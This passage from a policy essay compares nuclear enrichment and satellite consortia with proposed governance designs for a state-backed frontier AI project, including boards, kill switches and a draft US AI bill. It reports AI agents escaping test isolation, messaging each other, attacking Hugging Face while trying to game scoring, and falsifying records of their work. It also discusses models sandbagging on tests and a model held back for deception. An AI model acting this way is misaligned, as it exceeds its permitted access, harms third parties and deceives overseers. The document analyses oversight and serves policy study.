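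In 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant, and in return Iran could buy 10% of its output. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 towards future deliveries.

Iran held its stake through Sofidif, which was 40% Iranian and 60% French. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a document that lists Sofidif as holding 25% of Eurodif and France as holding another 28% directly. Iran's share of Sofidif therefore amounted to 10% of Eurodif. But France controlled Sofidif, and if it voted Sofidif's shares along with its own, it had 53% of the votes, so Iran had very little say in running a plant it had helped pay for.

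Iran was the first to break the agreement. After the 1979 revolution, its new government, which did not initially want nuclear power, cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back, while French companies demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American prices had nearly tripled by then, so this bought much less than the original $1 billion would have in 1974.

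By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran remained an indirect shareholder, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 settlement left it with no right to enriched uranium and no access to the technology. Iran could still receive dividends until 2007, when France blocked them under United Nations sanctions.

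Iran cites this history as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself, but the history only partly supports that claim. Iran cancelled the original order, and it had begun buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in 1987, before France refused. Eurodif also supplied its other partners, which stayed on good terms with France. But Iran is right that its share in a foreign plant gave it no way to obtain uranium once the host government objected.

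### What each partner could count on

| | Intelsat, 1964–73 | Urenco | Eurodif, for Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Votes by expected use; major decisions needed some allied support | A veto for each government over transfers abroad and major plants | An indirect 10%, through a company that France controlled |
| Technology | Free use of jointly funded inventions, but only for Intelsat's network | Shared among the three countries under common secrecy rules | None |
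| Benefits | Satellite service, a return on investment and a chance of contracts | A third of the profits and a promise of supply | A right to buy 10% of the output, which later lapsed, and dividends |
| Exit | Three months' notice and a share of existing commitments | A year's notice, after the first ten years; secrecy and peaceful-use duties continue | A dispute that lasted about twelve years |

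A partner's position depended heavily on where the equipment was. Each Urenco country could have a plant at home. The first were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, and Germany got one later. Iran's plant was in France. An ally that paid for an AI data centre in Texas would be closer to Iran's position than the Netherlands', whatever its voting rights, because the American government could order the operator to cut the ally off. Data centres in several member countries would give the partners more security, but would also give thieves more places to steal the weights.

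An AI project would need to adapt Intelsat's voting rules, because a deadlock could let training continue. Intelsat's thresholds applied to decisions to act, such as buying a satellite, so a deadlock meant that nothing happened. In an AI project, cautious allies can delay a model's release if it requires their votes, but if pausing a training run requires the same votes, the United States can continue the run over their objections. A 60-day wait before the threshold falls would also be far too long if a model had already started behaving dangerously.

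Exit rules may be the hardest part of these arrangements for an AI project to copy. A country that left Intelsat kept some engineering knowledge and had a bill to pay. Urenco's treaty keeps a departing country's secrecy duties in force, which is realistic for designs that take years to turn into a working plant. A country that left an AI project could promise to delete its copy of the weights, but its former partners would have no reliable way to check that it had.

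## Designs for a state-backed frontier AI project, tested against the record

A partner that leaves an AI project could secretly keep a copy of the model, a problem that never arose with satellites or centrifuges. AI also differs from them in several other ways that affect which of the older lessons still apply.

### How far the comparisons hold

American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are leading policy astray, but accepts that an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage within half an hour, while a model does it later, through whoever chooses to misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release.

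Four days after that article, Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* a former safety lead's view that releases need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about weapons and the other about power stations. Power stations also serve the public, and the best evidence for strict outside regulation comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors, not from the bomb programme.

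The Energy Department controls its contractors partly by owning the sites they run. Owning an AI laboratory would give the government much less control, because model weights are easy to copy and researchers can resign. The thefts and security lapses at Urenco's subcontractor and Los Alamos are therefore more relevant to AI than the Sellafield takeover, where most staff had few other employers to go to.

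The lessons about fees apply less to a company with large private funding, though such funding does not weaken a government's legal power to withhold permission. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about four times what the Energy Department spent on all its laboratory and plant contracts in 2015. A government can influence a contractor that depends on it by cutting its fee, but a company with that much private capital might barely notice.

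AI companies also sell one model while they train the next, and the sales help pay for the research, whereas Rocky Flats sold nothing to the public. A state project without products would have to replace that revenue, and it would lack the millions of users who find faults in a released model. One that sold products would face the same conflict between commercial and public aims that USEC did.

Safety is much harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. Reactor designers have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, but AI has no comparable standard. The Atomic Energy Commission could test emergency cooling by breaking a pipe in Idaho and measuring the temperature. Until AI researchers have tests that good, a regulator cannot simply copy nuclear licensing. It would need to pay for research into better tests and protect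 that budget from the managers of the next training run.

Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. It may recognise a test and deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, or behave well only until the developer starts using it. This weakens any oversight that relies on the operator's own checks, as the Energy Department's did at Y-12, because the model may have misled the operator too.

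Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI chips make the nuclear comparison stronger. At many steps in the chip supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore find and restrict the largest training runs fairly easily, as long as progress keeps depending on computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would make this harder.

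### One project under a board with binding powers

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already gathered AGI development into one project, and looks for ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. Before each major step, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The board would have to approve it by a supermajority at four kinds of checkpoint:

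1. before the main training run begins;
2. after that run, before the developers refine the model;
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project;
4. whenever the developers want to give the model more data, computing power or access to other systems.

A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. A special inspector general could audit the safety work. If an employee used the right to halt a training run, one designated colleague would carry out the order. The project would keep that colleague away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt through that colleague.

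Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that started the project to beat China might not accept a pause for long.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's long shutdowns support the idea of a board that can refuse permission. Appointments could be a problem, because the proposal models them on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which had only one member in late 2026. The Energy Department can keep working without the safety board, but this project could not pass a checkpoint without a vote from its own board. A president in a hurry would therefore want to fill the seats quickly, and might look for people who would say yes.

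### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the AI companies would carry out the largest training runs together in heavily guarded facilities. They would start with a pilot, increase their investment according to its results, then absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would be a major reason to join.

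Starting with a pilot is sensible because governments have often extended arrangements before learning whether they worked. But absorbing the remaining projects has become much more expensive since 2024, when investors valued the leading AI companies at a small fraction of their current value. Belfield also expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes William MacAskill's much more specific design for a multinational project, although he is sure that many of the details are wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the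 other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23% in stages.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The voting threshold may add little. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the threshold alone. It would also have enough if companies later bought nearly all of the remaining 23%, because companies get no votes.

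Major decisions would need the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so any four could block one. This is the main check, but it does not cover continuing a training run, which is not listed as a major decision. The United States could therefore continue a run over everyone else's objections.

To prevent an American takeover, MacAskill would put half of the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. Allies could then stop a training run without winning a vote, which Intelsat's voting rules would not allow. But they would have to trust the United States not to disconnect the switches on its territory. The project would also split the encrypted weights among the founding countries, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights.

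Like Intelsat's founders, the partners would begin with interim rules. Permanent rules would be due five years after the project achieved AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members missed their target date for permanent rules by three years. Even if this project met its deadline, the new rules might come too late to help the allies. MacAskill expects the allies to bargain with their chips, talent and markets, but the United States might need all three much less once it had AGI.

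Cost is another obstacle. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and estimates that the largest run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Private investors might pay part of this, but they would expect a return, which could recreate some of USEC's problems.

### Private ownership and a public testing laboratory

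*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Share classes could carry different numbers of votes, with the most powerful perhaps reserved for countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The host government could still ban a product or stop development until the company met safety standards. It would promise not to seize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

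The argument for this model is that property law is older and more familiar than a new international body would be. Foreign investors would also have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned, and a project that belonged only to Americans would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Bostrom compares American nationalization with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Nationalization would score about 0.96 and global share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so the difference is small and both outcomes would be extremely unequal.

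In the version with a single company, the host government might subsidise it and keep advanced chips from its competitors. Its official status could also let it raise money cheaply and buy up those competitors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a similar advantage, and taxpayers had to rescue them. Bostrom hopes that powerful shareholders would defend the company against expropriation, but they could just as easily defend it against a strict regulator.

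The industry came fairly close to this model in 2025, and Anthropic's share sale has brought it closer. The model is therefore easy to adopt, but its safety depends almost entirely on government rules that the proposal leaves to others. The proposal suggests, though, that officials might have to work inside the company because ordinary rule-making would be too slow.

A much smaller proposal would have the government test frontier models without building them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends that the Commerce Department sponsor an FFRDC to do this. A prototype with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites an existing centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

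Pay is the main reason to use an FFRDC. AI companies often offer people with new doctorates twice the maximum that most federal employees can earn, and senior researchers at least five times as much. An FFRDC could pay more than an agency and let its researchers publish. It would give the government some of the expertise that Naval Reactors has and the Energy Department often lacked. But recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, so one that Commerce announced in December 2026 would open around June 2028. The laboratory would also need a legal right to examine companies' unreleased models, and government sponsorship would not give it one.

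### Should the state own it at all?

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalization and partial public stakes. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies, methods and uses of AI deserved support, and would choose worse than a competitive market. He thinks general taxes and regulations could deal with the risks instead.

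USEC's history offers some support for this view. Once the country had only one enricher, its regulator could not risk punishing it. But competition is also dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an Anthropic safety policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead. A single state project could set one standard for when to pause, although it might still feel pressure from China.

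Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich people should not control. Ackerman attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage, and treats the threshold as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because such a threshold normally determines when special rules apply, and ordinary law still applies below it.

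Ackerman's better argument is that secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating its power in order to attract investors. But public ownership would not necessarily help them find out. The government owned Rocky Flats, yet people living near the plant did not know about its leaks.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress has so far focused on rules for private developers. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

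The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would apply its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days. If lives were in immediate danger, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

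Twice a year, each of these companies would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the center and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Companies would have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, but the draft does not directly oblige them to follow the advice. The energy secretary has similar freedom over the nuclear safety board's recommendations.

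The auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. This might persuade good firms to take the work, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. If an auditor approved a model that turned out to be unsafe, the center could still revoke the auditor's licence. The rules would lapse after three years, and until then states could not regulate the development of AI models.

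A state-backed project might escape most of these rules. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and a government laboratory with no sales might not reach the revenue threshold. That would repeat the gap Congress left at the weapons plants in 1974.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It keeps the audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared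 Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Like Sanders's bill, they will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of several models, including one that it used only internally. It meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

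The designs all predate the attack, so some of these answers are inferences.

| Arrangement | Whom would the developer have had to tell? | Who could have stopped the work? | Who would have investigated? | Who would have paid for the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What existed in July 2026 | Nobody, under federal AI law | OpenAI | OpenAI, and outsiders it invited | OpenAI, if a court ordered it to |
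| Single government project | The board, the auditors, the risk team and the White House | Any technical employee, the board or the president | The project's auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general | Probably taxpayers |
| Allied partnership | The partner governments | The partners | The partners | The partners |
| Multinational project | The draft treaty does not specify | The United States by vote, or a founder with a kill switch | The draft treaty does not specify | Probably the project's investors |
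| Company open to global investors | Whomever the host country's law named | The company or the host government | Whomever the host country's law named | The company's shareholders |
| Public testing laboratory | Nobody, without a new law | The company | The laboratory, if the company let it in | The company |
| Great American AI Act | The Commerce Department's center | The company | A licensed auditor | The company, if a court ordered it to |

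The attack began on July 11 and faded the next day, so the draft Act's 15-day reporting deadline was too long to help stop it. If OpenAI had discovered the incident on July 13, it would have had until July 28 to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a much faster channel, modelled on an American system that cut the average time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. None of the designs specifically requires the developer to warn the victim, although the victim here, Hugging Face, had the most immediate use for a warning.

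A right to halt the work helps only if somebody notices the danger. The agents had been exchanging messages for more than two days before the attack. METR could not explain why many of them stopped at about the same time early on July 12. No employee could have read everything that tens of thousands of agents did, so the project would have needed reliable automatic monitoring as well as the right to halt the work.

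The single government project would disconnect its training data centres from outside networks. This would have been a big advantage, because agents in a test there could not have reached Hugging Face. But at the project's checkpoints, testing is mainly a way to find out whether a model is safe to use. In July the test itself was dangerous, so the board would also need to approve the conditions for risky tests.

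OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, to investigate on its premises for six days. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out earlier incidents and a later compromise of its systems. It could also remove non-public information from their report. The scope of the investigation excluded OpenAI's planned remedies.

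To read their roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' work, the researchers had to rely on AI tools that often made mistakes. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified small parts of what they had done. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions during drafting. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing so much.

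A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access that federal investigators get after a plane crash. METR itself has called for deeper investigations, including into whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

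The draft Act would give investigators stronger rights. The center could order an extra audit after an incident, and the auditor would have to record any limits on its access. But the audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center would publish only summaries of its findings. The public might therefore learn less from a compulsory audit than it did from METR's voluntary one.

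California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If a contractor had been running the same test for the government, the government might have indemnified it, leaving taxpayers to pay. The penalties in the draft Act would go to the government, not to victims such as Hugging Face. The nuclear indemnity at least pays victims without making them prove which company was at fault, and none of these designs includes anything similar.

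### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also shown that a private company can hold back a model without being ordered to. In September 2026 it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

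OpenAI's decision is evidence against the view that a company will always put a product before safety. By contrast, Rockwell and the Energy Department kept Rocky Flats running for years despite problems they knew about. But OpenAI made its decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders had to rely mostly on OpenAI and press reports for the test results.

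A company can hold back a product and still use the model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a rule covering only public releases would not have stopped them.
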